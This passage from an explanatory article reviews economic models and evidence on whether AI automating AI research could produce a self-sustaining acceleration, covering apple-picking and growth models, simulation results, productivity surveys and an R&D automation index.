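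The model therefore predicts a jump each time a better agent arrives, followed by a return to the pace that people set. Running the same agent for twice as long doesn't give twice the progress. In practice the jumps could be hard to tell apart, because companies release new models often and human discoveries create new work for agents. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work to a well-optimised program.

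The nanoGPT speedrun offers some support for the apple-picking model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a test by METR found that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. An agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent's result comes from a single run, and newer AI models have since done much better on the speedrun's optimiser track. Those later results don't count against the apple-picking model, which would also predict a higher plateau for each new AI model.

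Progress can also level off if AI improves only part of a training system, because the rest soon takes up most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They think agents are likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new networks.

Gains could still compound. In a second version of Cunningham and Shetty's model, the apples an agent finds make the next agent taller. If an agent's reach rises by a small amount d, it finds f × d more apples, where f is how densely apples grow at that height. Those apples raise the next agent's reach by β × f × d, where β is the height gained per apple. If βf is above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and agents can keep improving without people. If the tree has few apples just above the agents' reach, progress stalls until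 people find something new. Compounding therefore depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what current agents can find, which nobody has measured.

### More AI researchers or better ones

Tadepalli combines the two approaches. In the simple growth model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computation, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

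An explosion needs both to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else up. Tadepalli assumes a σ of 0.61 between tasks, which means that one kind of work can't easily replace another. Research output can then never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−2.56),

where L is what the human researchers could produce alone and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With half of the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour can raise output only about sixfold. With 90 percent automated, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without doing any more work in total.

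Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 1.07. For capability, the estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. If METR's test tasks are a fair sample of research work, each doubling would automate about 60 percent of the work people still had to do. The resulting r is 3.45.

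When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both values were above 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of cases, which is more informative. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

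The result for capability is uncertain because it relies on 96 test tasks and assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. A month-long project that needs good judgement about what to try may be harder for AI than a month of routine programming. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would be a further limit.

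### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by asking how much each improvement in AI models has helped research so far. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself is

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The return to research is again r, which they set to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the last factor at about 6.5 from the relation between training computation and index scores. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

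One estimate of how much each point has added compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

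The true figure is probably below 9 percent, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and because research also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't add. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to 2 to 4 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency across all of training has risen tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's reviewer guesses, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent from Anthropic's survey. If research inputs have grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. For example, if productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points would have added about 17 percent. Cunningham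 and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The companies' own figures all show rapid growth in the use of AI, though they measure different things:

- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress.
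- Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in research with those of its staff. Mythos Preview's choice was better in 64 percent of cases, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI was willing to spend on such tools, but not what it gained from them.

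Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring how much of the research AI can do. The company divided its work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over. In a September 2026 post, it reported that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks they include.

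A share of 26 percent is a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking its work.

People also define "recursive self-improvement" differently. According to METR, some use it for any use of AI in AI research, others for full automation, and others only for progress that keeps accelerating. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even if such a system is built, progress could slow down afterward, as it does in the growth model when y is larger than x. In a 2025 survey, the median expert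 gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) gave 8 percent.

The two METR researchers who helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Labs could test directly whether computing power is a bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing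 power, or both.
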